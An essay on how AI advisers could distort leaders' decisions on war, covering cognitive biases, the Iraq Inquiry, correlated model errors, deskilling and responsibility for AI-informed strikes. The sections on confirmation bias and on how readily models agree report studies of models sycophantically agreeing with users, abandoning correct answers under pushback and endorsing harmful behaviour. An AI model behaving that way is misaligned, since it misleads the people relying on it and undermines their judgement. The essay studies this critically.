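Leaders misjudged wars long before chatbots existed. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* names four biases that contribute to such misjudgements: overconfidence, the planning fallacy, the illusion of validity and the prominence effect. The planning fallacy is underestimating how long a plan will take and what it will cost. The illusion of validity is feeling sure of a judgement because the evidence fits together neatly. The prominence effect is choosing the option that does best on the consideration that is easiest to defend, often national security, and neglecting the others. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots. The best-measured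 way this could happen is through language models' tendency to agree with their users.

### Confirmation bias

People with confirmation bias look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and give it more weight. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found something similar in government archives when she studied how leaders judged an adversary's long-term intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports. Its cases are Britain facing Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

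According to Yarhi-Milo's theory of selective attention, leaders judge an adversary by their own expectations, by their own theories of what behaviour reveals, and by vivid impressions, especially from face-to-face meetings. This explanation fitted the records better than the theoretical expectation that leaders would look at sacrifices by the adversary, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, or at changes in its armed forces. A hawkish leader is likely to see even a real sacrifice as a trick. Intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons, which they know most about. Debenedetti (2016) reports in *Q&A* that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

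Vivid impressions can be right or wrong. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that the Soviet leader really wanted change, which was much closer to the truth. Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess whether leaders judged their adversaries correctly, so her finding that they select evidence does not mean they always select it badly.

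A language model makes this selection easier. Suppose an adversary pulls troops back from a border, and a suspicious president asks a chatbot how the withdrawal could hide preparations for an attack. The chatbot lists six plausible ways. Every item may be accurate, but the list doesn't include an estimate of how likely a trick is, because the president didn't ask for one. Once an aide puts the list in a briefing paper, it looks like the result of an investigation. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns of AI handing leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

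Her earlier findings suggest one limit to this danger, since leaders who ignore dry reports from analysts may ignore them from software too. But a chatbot can tell a story, answer follow-up questions and imitate the foreign leader, so it may hold a president's attention where tables of missile numbers have not.

### How readily models agree

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy by how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer is disputed, how often it shares an opinion the user has expressed, and how often it protects the user's self-image. In a crisis, a sycophantic model might drop a correct reading of a satellite image because a minister objected, express hawkish views to a hawkish user, or assure a president that an ultimatum was reasonable.

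Larger models are not necessarily less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 popular models with questions about users' own behaviour. CounterPunch's *The Sycophancy Machine* (2026) reports that the models responded sycophantically nearly 50% more often than people did, and endorsed problematic behaviour, some of it illegal or dangerous, almost half of the time.

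Cheng's team also had people discuss real personal conflicts with a model. For some participants, the team secretly instructed the model to treat the user as reasonable and justified. These participants became less willing to apologise, and saw the flattering model as objective and more trustworthy than the ordinary version. Personal quarrels are very different from decisions about war, and the instruction made the model more flattering than it would normally be. But if people mistake flattery for objectivity in their own quarrels, a president may also fail to notice flattery in an assessment of a foreign government.

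An adviser's agreement is useful evidence only if the adviser would have disagreed with a mistaken view. Suppose a president is 60% sure that an adversary will back down. A good adviser agrees 95% of the time when the president is right and 20% when the president is wrong, so the adviser's agreement should raise the president's confidence to 88%. A sycophantic model also agrees 95% of the time when the president is right, but it agrees 80% of the time when the president is wrong, so its agreement should raise confidence only to 64%. Its disagreement should lower confidence to 27%, so its rare objections deserve attention.

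A model can mislead in this way without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence people see. In its mathematical model, a perfectly rational person has a hypothesis, and the AI picks examples to fit it. If the person takes them for a fair sample, each example makes them more confident but brings them no closer to the truth. In an accompanying experiment, people had to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those given sycophantic examples found the rule less often and became overconfident, while random examples that fitted the true rule helped people by contradicting their expectations. An official who asks for "evidence that they are preparing to attack" is requesting much the same biased sample, although a government's intentions, unlike a number puzzle, may not have one right answer.

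Developers could reduce sycophancy. In the Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says that obsequious and overconfident answers result from companies' decisions and are not inherent to the technology. Reducing sycophancy is difficult partly because people like to hear agreement and their ratings help train the models. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* article reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A government that wanted its software to feel like a trusted colleague might therefore get worse advice.

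### Anchoring and false precision

People's estimates tend to be pulled towards the first number they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of numbers and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A forecast probably has at least as much influence as the wheel, because it is meant to be relevant. If the first paper a cabinet reads puts the chance of retaliation at 20%, ministers may argue over whether it is 15% or 30% without seriously considering 70%.

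Software can also make a guess look like a measurement. A warning system might report a "71.4%" chance of attack, but in the earlier example the same alarm would have implied only a 32% chance if officials had started with a lower estimate of the danger. No intelligence agency can make that starting estimate precisely, so an honest report would give the whole range. Scores from language models are even less stable, as Chupilkin found when he added one sentence to his prompt.

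This is a poor reason to go back to expressing probabilities in words, which can mislead just as badly. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the assessment later said he had meant about 30%. Kennedy approved a version of the plan, and it failed within days. Even a rough estimate of 30% might have led to a better debate.

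### Groupthink

The Bay of Pigs was also one of the psychologist Irving Janis's main examples of groupthink. Several of Kennedy's advisers had doubts about the landing, and Arthur Schlesinger later reproached himself for keeping so quiet in the meetings. AI could make such silence more common. If all the advisers have prepared with the same machine-written summary, fewer of them will have doubts, and those who do will have to dispute the software's output as well as their colleagues' views.

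A leader can also use a model's answer to end an argument. *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, in The Business Times, describes one case. Critics had objected to South Korean president Lee Jae-myung's plan to invite officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting, and he replied in a post that he had checked with Google's Gemini. The subject was domestic, and Gemini may have been right. The post caused a public outcry, but a junior official in a closed meeting would find it harder to object.

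Governments may also lose some of the people who would have objected. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said that he would now use AI instead of hiring 20 economists, then said he would keep a skeleton staff. In Mint's *AI advising the White House?*, a former council staffer replies that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, which AI models tend not to do. In the 1960s the economist Kenneth Arrow, then on the staff, wrote a memo opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. In the writer's experience, staff economists object more often than political appointees because they have less to lose. This is one insider's account, and it concerns economic policy. A model has even less to lose than a staff economist, so if it rarely objects, the likely reason is how developers trained it or what officials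 asked it.

### Iraq in 2003

Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. The decision rested on what the Inquiry called an ingrained belief among officials that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological weapons, wanted more, and could hide them from inspectors. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed assessments, relied too heavily on Saddam's past behaviour. When Iraq denied having weapons, officials took the denial as more concealment.

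Neither the committee nor the policy-makers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. The Inquiry thought the committee should have formally reassessed its judgements after the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported on 14 February 2003, or at the latest after his report of 7 March. Chilcot said that the intelligence assessments were not challenged and should have been.

A current language model could write the missing paper, arguing that Saddam had no weapons of mass destruction, in less than a minute. But someone would have had to ask for it, and the original problem was that nobody did. A model trained on the newspapers and government statements of 2002 would also have reflected the assumption that the weapons existed. Researchers can't test this by giving the old evidence to one of today's models, because its training data includes the later finding that there were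 none.

Software would have been more useful for tracking sources. In September 2002 Britain's Secret Intelligence Service circulated reports from a new source on Iraqi chemical weapons, one of which mentioned glass containers. Someone pointed out that chemical munitions do not normally use glass, and that the film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agent in glass beads. By February 2003 the service had concluded that the source was lying, but it did not tell the prime minister's office, as it should have. A system that linked every claim to its source could have flagged each paper that relied on him, but only if the service had entered its doubts, and intelligence agencies closely guard information about their sources, even from one another.

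Software could also have prompted officials to update their estimates. Suppose they were 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought that each round of inspections had a 50% chance of finding some if they existed. After one round that found nothing, they should have been 82% sure, and after three, about 53%. Officials who believed that Iraq could hide everything would have expected inspectors to find nothing whether or not it had weapons, so empty sites would not have changed their minds. A program would accept either assumption, but officials would at least have had to state theirs, and a minister could then have asked what evidence would prove it wrong.

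AI might have made the published case for war worse. The government's dossier of September 2002 presented uncertain intelligence with too much confidence, and language models have a similar weakness. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found in 2025 that models' summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad generalisations. Newer models may do better, but a long assessment is summarised several times before it reaches a cabinet, and each summary could drop a qualifier such as "probably".

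Other failures had little to do with information. Tony Blair had written to President Bush in July 2002, "I will be with you, whatever." A prime minister who has made that promise is more likely to ask a model how to win over Parliament than whether to go to war. Officials had also identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion, so Chilcot rejected the defence that the chaos afterwards was visible only in hindsight. Ministers would have learned little from an AI-generated list of risks. Robin Cook, a senior minister who resigned over the war, correctly concluded without AI that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term. He said so the day before Parliament's vote, but it did not change the decision to go to war.

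### When three reports are really one

Before the same war, American intelligence had several reports that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. They seemed to support one another, but the case depended largely on a single defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning. He had made the story up. AI could create the same false agreement on a larger scale if several agencies use the same model.

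Imagine that three agencies each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an adversary has decided to attack. Each is 80% reliable, which means that it gives the right answer 80% of the time whichever answer is true. Before they report, the odds are even. If they work independently and all say yes, then:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{three yeses}) = \frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 98.5\%$$

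If all three used the same model and the same data, they would always give the same answer. The second and third reports would add nothing, so confidence should stay at 80%. A president who believed the higher figure would expect to be wrong about once in 65 such cases but would be wrong once in five.

Leaders will usually be unsure whether the reports are independent, so the table shows how much confidence three yeses justify, depending on how likely all three are to be copies of one answer.

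| Chance that the reports share one model and its data | Confidence after three yeses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% |
| 100% | 80% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared source triples the risk of error, from about 1.5% to almost 5%. Unanimity is itself a reason to suspect a shared source, because three independent agencies of this quality would all agree only 52% of the time, whereas agencies repeating one source would always agree. A leader who initially saw a 50% chance of a shared source should raise that to 66% after hearing the same answer three times.

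Buying models from different companies would help less than it seems. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and agencies may give them the same intercepts. Staffs across the Pentagon already share the few commercial models on GenAI.mil, so two staffs that think they are checking each other's work could easily be using the same model.

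### Losing the skill

All of these problems could arise in a single crisis. Deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they let a machine do the work, would take years, and a government might notice it only when the machine was wrong or unavailable.

There is good evidence of deskilling in other fields. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots could still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before they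 started using it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI use may explain part of the drop.

Few heads of government have ever started a war, so they have little specific skill to lose. Their advisers are at greater risk of losing skill. An intelligence analyst learns to judge a foreign government by drafting assessments, getting some of them wrong and hearing why. If a model writes the drafts and the analyst only approves them, the analyst gets less practice. Replacing junior staff altogether, as Furman suggested for economists, would save money at first, but in 20 years there might be few senior people able to tell when the model was wrong.

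The philosopher Shannon Vallor extends this worry to ethics. Following Aristotle, she compares moral judgement to a craft that people learn by dealing with real cases, seeing the results and correcting themselves. She argues that if machines take over enough of these cases, people will get too little practice and their judgement will weaken, which she calls moral deskilling. It is plausible that moral judgement depends on practice, and the evidence from pilots and doctors supports this by analogy, but nobody has measured whether people who use AI for moral decisions become worse at making them. Measuring this would be hard because researchers would first have to agree on the right answers. Vallor also accepts that technology can improve moral skill. For example, a system that required a defence minister to state who would be killed would give the minister practice in moral judgement.

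### The tragic sensibility

Renic argues that leaders need a "tragic sensibility" to decide on war, and that AI could damage it. This sensibility is an awareness that they cannot foresee or control what a war will do, and that even a justified war does terrible harm. Leaders develop it by struggling with uncertainty and moral conflict. Decision-support systems present war as a problem with a best answer and give leaders false confidence that they have found it. Leaders who rely on such systems will therefore struggle less and lose the sensibility that might have held them back.

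The claim that leaders need this awareness is a moral one, but it has some historical support, since governments began wars in 1914 and 2003 with far too much confidence in how they would go. The claim about false confidence is partly testable, and the work on anchoring and sycophancy makes it credible. The effect depends on a system's design, however, because a system can display a range of outcomes as easily as a single score. No evidence yet supports the last step of the argument, that using these systems makes leaders less aware of tragedy over time.

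Many leaders have lacked this sensibility without using AI, so AI can't take it from them. Software might even improve their decisions. It could list past wars that began with a promise of quick victory, and show how long they lasted and how many people died. Renic could fairly answer that reading about other people's disasters isn't the same as feeling responsible for one's own, but the list might still delay an invasion.

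### States that stop learning

Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that a state can learn in a way that goes beyond what its individual officials learn. It reflects on what it did and then changes its rules, procedures and culture, so the lesson remains after those officials have left. Their main example is the Iraq Inquiry, which examined the decision to go to war in detail. The government afterwards reviewed how officials shared information and challenged advice. Erskine and Davis don't claim that this worked perfectly or will prevent another unlawful war.

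They then argue that such learning is necessary, though not sufficient, for a state to accept international rules of restraint as its own. If AI weakens this learning, the state will also become less responsive to criticism when it breaks those rules. They expect AI to enter the process at many points, so ministers could not simply exclude it. They call this "Borgs in the org", a phrase from a 2008 publication by Griffith and colleagues. The Borg are a half-machine species in *Star Trek*.

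Erskine and Davis see four obstacles to learning. New systems would reroute information and so break the existing lines of command and accountability, at least for a while. Reviewers could not find out why an opaque model produced an output that influenced a decision. Models trained on the past would favour what states have done before and make new options harder to see. The fourth obstacle is institutional automation bias, in which deference to machines becomes part of how the organisation works. In its weaker form, many individuals defer at different levels and the effects add up. In its stronger form, the organisation's procedures require deference. For example, they might leave less and less time to check a forecast, until people regard the check as pointless and abolish it.

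Evidence supports some of these claims. The Inquiry shows that a state can review a decision to go to war, and that such a review depends on finding out who believed what and why. The stronger form of institutional automation bias may already have occurred in wartime targeting, if Kahn and colleagues are right that Israeli officers followed Lavender because of their commanders' policy. Companies want governments to reorganise around their products, and Rhombus Power's representatives have called for changing processes "designed around the inputs of human beings". No government is known to have reorganised in this way for decisions to start wars, and Erskine and Davis describe their article as a provocation for others to test.

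Their point about relying on the past is weaker than it looks, because people are prone to the same mistake. In 2003, human analysts assumed that Saddam would keep behaving as he had before. Learning and restraint are also only loosely linked. A state can obey a rule because it fears sanctions, and it can learn the wrong lesson, such as how to present a weak case more convincingly next time.

AI could also help governments counter bias and remember past judgments. An article on Lawfare argues that AI would surely have improved President Kennedy's intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. "Surely" is too strong, because software can't count soldiers nobody has detected. But a system that searched old files could show a new minister that the agency now predicting an easy victory had predicted one before, or that an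 assumption everyone treats as fact came from a single ten-year-old report. Governments tend to forget such things because ministers and officials move on.

AI tools can also keep a complete record of what officials asked and what answers they received. The Iraq Inquiry spent seven years assembling its account from documents and witnesses, and such a record could have shortened that work. Erskine and Davis call this kind of access a "veneer" because it preserves the output without explaining how the model arrived at it. Even so, an inquiry would often learn more from the questions than from the answers. If officials had asked 50 times where Iraq was hiding its weapons and never whether it had any, the log would show it. A government could learn a good deal from that if it kept the log and let someone not involved in the decision read it.

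## Who is responsible for a decision that AI informed

A log of officials' questions can show how a decision went wrong, but somebody still has to answer for it. Some philosophers think that when a machine has helped to cause a wrong, there may be nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible. They call this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 in a paper about machines that learn as they operate. Applied to advice on going to war, the argument runs as follows:

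1. An AI system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible for what it produces.
2. No single person controlled or foresaw the output.
3. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

### A false forecast of attack

Suppose a government has bought a system that forecasts attacks. During a border dispute, the system estimates a 94% chance that a neighbouring state will attack within three days. The leader orders air strikes on the neighbour's missile bases, killing 200 soldiers and 30 civilians. The neighbour had in fact been holding an exercise and had no plan to attack.

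Five people had a part in this, and each of them knew something that should have made the others more careful.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chief engineer | The system had learned from only 60 past build-ups, and nobody had tested it in a crisis | Refused to sell it for use in crises, or made it show a range instead of one figure |
| Integrator, who installed it in the defence ministry | The developer's manual warned against using it in a crisis, but the ministry's one-page briefing format had no room for the warning | Insisted on a format that included the warning |
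| Analyst | An intercepted message said that the neighbour's reservists would go home in ten days | Put the message beside the forecast instead of in an annex |
| Military adviser | The system had raised three false alarms in two years | Told the leader about them |
| Leader | The 94% came from an AI system, and the strike would work just as well a day later | Asked how often the system had been wrong, waited a day, or telephoned the neighbour's leader |

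None of them wanted an unjustified war, and their excuses are ordinary and in some cases fairly good. The integrator was following the ministry's rules, the analyst had two hours, and the adviser assumed the leader already knew about the false alarms.

### Where the argument fails

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the system is not responsible. Toni Erskine describes a moral agent as something that can understand what morality requires, reflect on its own reasons and act on the result. She thinks a machine would also have to be able to evaluate and revise its programmers' instructions. The forecasting system can do none of this, and switching it off as a punishment would be absurd. Erskine does not require consciousness, so she leaves open the possibility that some future machine will qualify. Even then, sharing responsibility with a machine would hardly absolve the leader.

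Nobody chose the figure of 94%. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that whatever a system seems to decide is the product of goals, limits and permissions that people chose. The developer did choose the training examples, but that is very different from choosing or predicting a particular forecast.

This premise should be about the strike rather than the forecast. The strike caused the deaths, and the leader had complete control over whether to order it. If an automated self-defence system had launched the missiles itself, the argument would be much harder to answer. Nobody could have predicted this particular false alarm, but anyone who knew about the earlier three could have predicted that there would be more.

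The principle that responsibility requires control and foresight is harder to dismiss. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* calls these the control and epistemic conditions. They explain why a driver who faints without warning is not to blame for the crash. A drunk driver is to blame, despite having little control at the moment of impact, because he had control when he started drinking. People are also to blame for ignorance they could easily have cured, such as the leader's ignorance of the three false alarms, which the leader never asked about.

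Institutions can go further and attach responsibility to a post. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because her job included building a crew that could act responsibly while she slept. Losing a command is a much milder penalty than prison, so it seems fair to require less control and foresight before imposing it.

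The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because several people can share responsibility even if no single person bears all of it. Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, which describes this case better. The leader bears most of it, for ordering a strike that could have waited. The adviser bears a good deal for keeping quiet about the false alarms, and the other three bear some.

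The argument that AI creates a responsibility gap is stronger if everyone in the case behaves well. Suppose the developer tests the system as far as anyone can, the warnings reach the leader, and the analyst finds no contrary evidence. The leader telephones the neighbour, gets no answer, and waits until the last safe moment to strike. Even a well-calibrated 94% forecast is wrong 6 times in 100, and this is one of those times. Blaming anybody would be unfair. But the same thing could happen with a forecast by human analysts, so AI has not created this gap. *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* (2024) argues that finding a "guilty" actor cannot solve many global problems, including humanitarian atrocities, and looks for a broader idea of responsibility for past events. Even with nobody to blame, the government that struck first would still owe its neighbour an explanation, and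 probably owe the victims' families compensation.

### The machine as an excuse

Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, worries more about leaders believing in a responsibility gap than about a real one. She calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility, the reassuring illusion that a machine can replace people as the responsible party. A leader who thinks the machine has taken on all or even some of the responsibility feels less need to be careful before a strike, when doubt could still prevent it.

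Erskine also describes the risk of "predicted permissibility", in which a system makes people too certain that a war is justified. In the case, the falsely precise 94% figure strengthens the leader's claim of self-defence. She expects both risks to make starting a war seem more permissible than it is.

Nobody has measured whether heads of government feel less responsible after taking AI advice, but they can shift blame without it. In December 2005 President George W. Bush said that he was responsible for the decision to invade Iraq, and also that much of the intelligence had turned out to be wrong. Three years later he called the intelligence failure the biggest regret of his presidency. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time of the invasion, published a memoir disputing the White House's account of his advice. A forecasting system can't dispute a leader's account, so it is easier to blame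 than a CIA director.

Filler thinks that any responsibility gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. He warns that AI can work as "a kind of moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation procedures leave leaders feeling that a technical process authorised the violence. He considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. The case supports him, because if the 94% had come from a paid informant who had already been wrong three times, nobody would call the leader blameless.

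He also denies that leaders can avoid blame by refusing to use AI. A commander who rejects a system that would probably have spared civilians is also responsible for their deaths. By the same reasoning, a leader who ignores a warning from a well-tested system, and then loses a city to the predicted attack, can't defend that choice by saying the warning came from a machine.

Filler's diagnosis doesn't cover the version of the case in which everyone was careful. It is also hard to apply to the original version, because the ministry may never have deliberately chosen its one-page format. Perhaps an official designed it ten years earlier for reports on fuel stocks, and everyone kept using it.

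### Many hands

So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. AI adds more contributors, some of them at companies that may not know how a ministry uses their product.

Better investigation would not solve the problem, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose each of the five people independently has a 40% chance of catching an error like the false forecast. All five then miss it about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). If one person gets careless and their chance drops to 10%, the error gets through about 12% of the time. If all five get equally careless, it gets through 59% of the time.

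Each of the five can point out that their own carelessness, taken alone, would have raised the risk by only 4 percentage points. Together these increases come to about 20 points, but the risk rose by 51. An investigator who judged each person as if the other four had been doing their jobs would leave most of the increase unexplained. The excuse is weaker for anyone who knew that the others were careless, because one careful person would then have cut the risk from 59% to 39%. The military adviser, who had good reason to doubt that anyone else would mention the false alarms, could have made a large difference.

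Erskine would account for the rest by also holding the state responsible. She argues that most states are moral agents in their own right. A state's procedures can commit it to a policy that some or all of its members don't want, it remains the same state when those members leave, and it can learn in the way she and Davis describe. She adds that only a group can wage war, so a judgement that mentions only individuals will be incomplete. In this case, the government as a whole bought an untested system and allowed two hours to check its forecasts.

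*How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, discusses a real case that did not involve AI: Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. The paper says that many of the individuals involved deserve blame, but argues that blaming only individuals risks missing the failures that the official report called "systemic". When the official report came out, the prime minister apologised on behalf of the state.

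A state can't feel guilt or go to prison, and sanctions against it hurt citizens who had no say in the decision. Erskine accepts that punishing a state can harm innocent people, and insists that individuals remain responsible for their own contributions. Individual responsibility is essential because a leader could otherwise blame "the state" as easily as a machine. Still, a state can pay compensation and change its procedures, which is more than any of the five could do alone. Whether the state has also broken international law is a separate question.

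### The people in the middle

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, think that people looking for someone to blame usually overlook integrators, who fit a system into the organisation. They distinguish integrators from developers, who create the system, and users, who include leaders and their advisers. An integrator might be a project manager, lawyer, engineer or expert on how people use machines. Integrators tell developers what users need and teach users what the outputs mean, a role the paper calls a "sandwich position". In an earlier version, *Integrators at War* (2025), they observe that hardly anyone notices integrators who do their job well, and that when something goes wrong people usually blame "design faults" or "user error".

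Neither label fits the false forecast well. The developer had put a warning in the manual, but it was lost when the integrator fitted the forecast into the ministry's one-page format, so the leader never saw it. The integrator was the only one of the five who had read the manual and also knew what the leader would see.

Müller and colleagues want integrators involved from the first discussions of what a ministry needs, through data collection, testing, installation and training, to maintenance and planning for an emergency shutdown. An integrator who joins after the ministry has signed the contract can do little except decide how to display the results.

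The most telling example from Müller and colleagues involves no AI. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed imminent strikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a messaging app. They accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had saved the journalist's number under another person's name. Signal's encryption worked. Müller and colleagues say that well-trained integrators would have spotted the danger. They probably would have, but officials willing to plan air strikes on a consumer app might have ignored the integrators.

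The account also makes it too easy to blame integrators. If their job is to make a system and its users work well together, almost any failure will look like bad integration in hindsight. The integrator in the case may have asked for a second page and been refused by a general. In their brief for Erskine's report, the same three researchers call for research on the imbalances of power between developers, integrators and users, and for clear rules on who is accountable if something goes wrong. Without such rules, the least powerful of the three groups seems likely to get the blame.

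The invented case stipulates that the forecast was false, but in a real case this would be hard to establish. Müller and colleagues describe a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's reading of troop movements as "near-impossible to falsify", so a leader who strikes first can always say that the enemy was about to attack. Captured documents or defectors sometimes settle such questions years later. But the five people can be judged fairly without such evidence. The analyst was wrong to leave the intercepted message in an annex even if the neighbour was about to attack.

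### Answering for a machine's output

Mitja Sienknecht thinks the responsibility gap is real and proposes to fill it with proxy responsibility, in which a designated person takes responsibility for the outputs of a system that cannot be responsible itself. She first set out the idea in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), which calls it ethically unacceptable for anyone to be able to use lethal violence with nobody to blame if it is wrong. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, she argues that governments need an AI oversight body to make proxy responsibility work.

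Sienknecht's brief for Erskine's report describes an advisory body within the military's organisation, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. Its members would be developers, integrators, decision-makers, people from civil society, and experts in law, ethics and technology. It would advise each group involved in a decision to use force, and Sienknecht also sees it as a form of democratic oversight. In *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), she also proposes dividing the decision-making process into compartments.

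Sienknecht claims that the body would create the conditions for attributing proxy responsibility to individuals. Presumably it would do this by giving one person the knowledge that was split among the five people in the case. Long before the crisis, the government would have made one named official answerable for the system's forecasts. That official would have had the manual, the record of false alarms, and colleagues who could explain both. When the forecast proved false, investigators would have known whom to ask, and the official could not have claimed ignorance.

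People sometimes accept responsibility for a forecast that nobody could have predicted, though making them answer for it may seem unfair. Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary, resigned after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although an official review later attached no blame to the government for Argentina's decision to invade. But he had run the Foreign Office for almost three years and could have changed how it watched Argentina. An official who answers for a machine's forecasts would need similar authority, would have to accept the job knowingly, and shouldn't face prison for bad luck.

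The official would also need to know roughly how often the system is wrong, just as an insurer needs to know roughly how many houses burn down. Without knowing this, an honest candidate would refuse the job, or accept it only on condition that nobody used the forecasts to justify a strike. Either would be a good result. Proxy responsibility may be more useful for making officials cautious beforehand than for finding someone to blame afterwards.

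Some governments would probably use the body as a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both the company's safety practices and the operator behind the wheel, who had been looking at her phone, but prosecutors charged only the operator.

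In the case of the false forecast, the leader could say that the oversight body had approved the system, and the official could take the blame, as the Uber operator did. Blame might also be spread among the body's many members, bringing back the problem of many hands. Some members would be developers, who might be judging their own products. Sienknecht concedes that "a substitute is never as good as the original", and discusses safeguards against the risks of an institutional solution. One safeguard would be to insist that sharing responsibility does not reduce anyone's part of it. The official would answer for letting the ministry use the forecast, and the leader would still answer in full for the strike.

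A bigger problem is that the body can only give advice. Suppose it had warned the ministry six months earlier that nobody had tested the system in a crisis, and the ministry had used the system anyway. The warning would have made the leader easier to blame, since ignorance would no longer be an excuse. But it wouldn't have prevented the strike, and it would be unfair to hold the body responsible for a forecast it had advised the ministry not to use.

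Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that boards overseeing AI have to keep asking which decisions a system is shaping, because the conditions that made their original approval meaningful may change. For example, an oversight body might approve a forecasting system for planning border patrols and never learn that a leader's staff had begun using it to decide whether to strike first.

Sienknecht's brief describes the body only as an adviser. Letting it veto the use of a particular system, though not the war itself, would give it real control and leave the decision on force with the elected leader. But in an emergency, a leader might miss a true warning because the body had not yet cleared the software, and its members would have to answer for that.

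## Justifying the decision in law and in public

A state that uses force also has to justify itself to other governments, whoever takes the blame at home. A state can consent to foreign forces acting on its territory, but governments that attack another country usually invoke the self-defence exception to the UN Charter's ban on force. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". Governments that invoke it must report to the Security Council immediately, which they normally do by letter. A government that had acted on an AI system's forecast would have to decide what to put in that letter.

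### A 90% chance of attack

Suppose a system gives a 90% probability that a neighbouring state will attack within 48 hours, but cannot provide reasons for the estimate. The prime minister asks the government's legal adviser whether the country may strike first.

Some lawyers would say no, because no attack has occurred. Others accept anticipatory self-defence, the use of force against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, who as US secretary of state in the 1840s protested about a British raid on an American steamboat. He wrote that the need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. A looser modern test allows a state to act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", when it would lose the chance to defend itself by waiting longer. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray,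 2018) notes that supporters of this test have cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction particularly in mind.

Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning no peaceful alternative would work, and proportionate, meaning the state uses no more force than it needs to defeat the attack.

| What the state must show | What the 90% figure offers | What the adviser would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An armed attack | A prediction of whatever the developers counted as an "attack" | Their definition, and evidence of which forces would attack which places |
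| Imminence | A deadline | Signs that the neighbour has decided to attack, and an estimate of how long a strike could wait |
| Necessity | Nothing | An assessment of whether a warning, mediation or stronger defences would stop the attack |
| Proportionality | Nothing | The likely scale of the attack, and the least force that would stop it |

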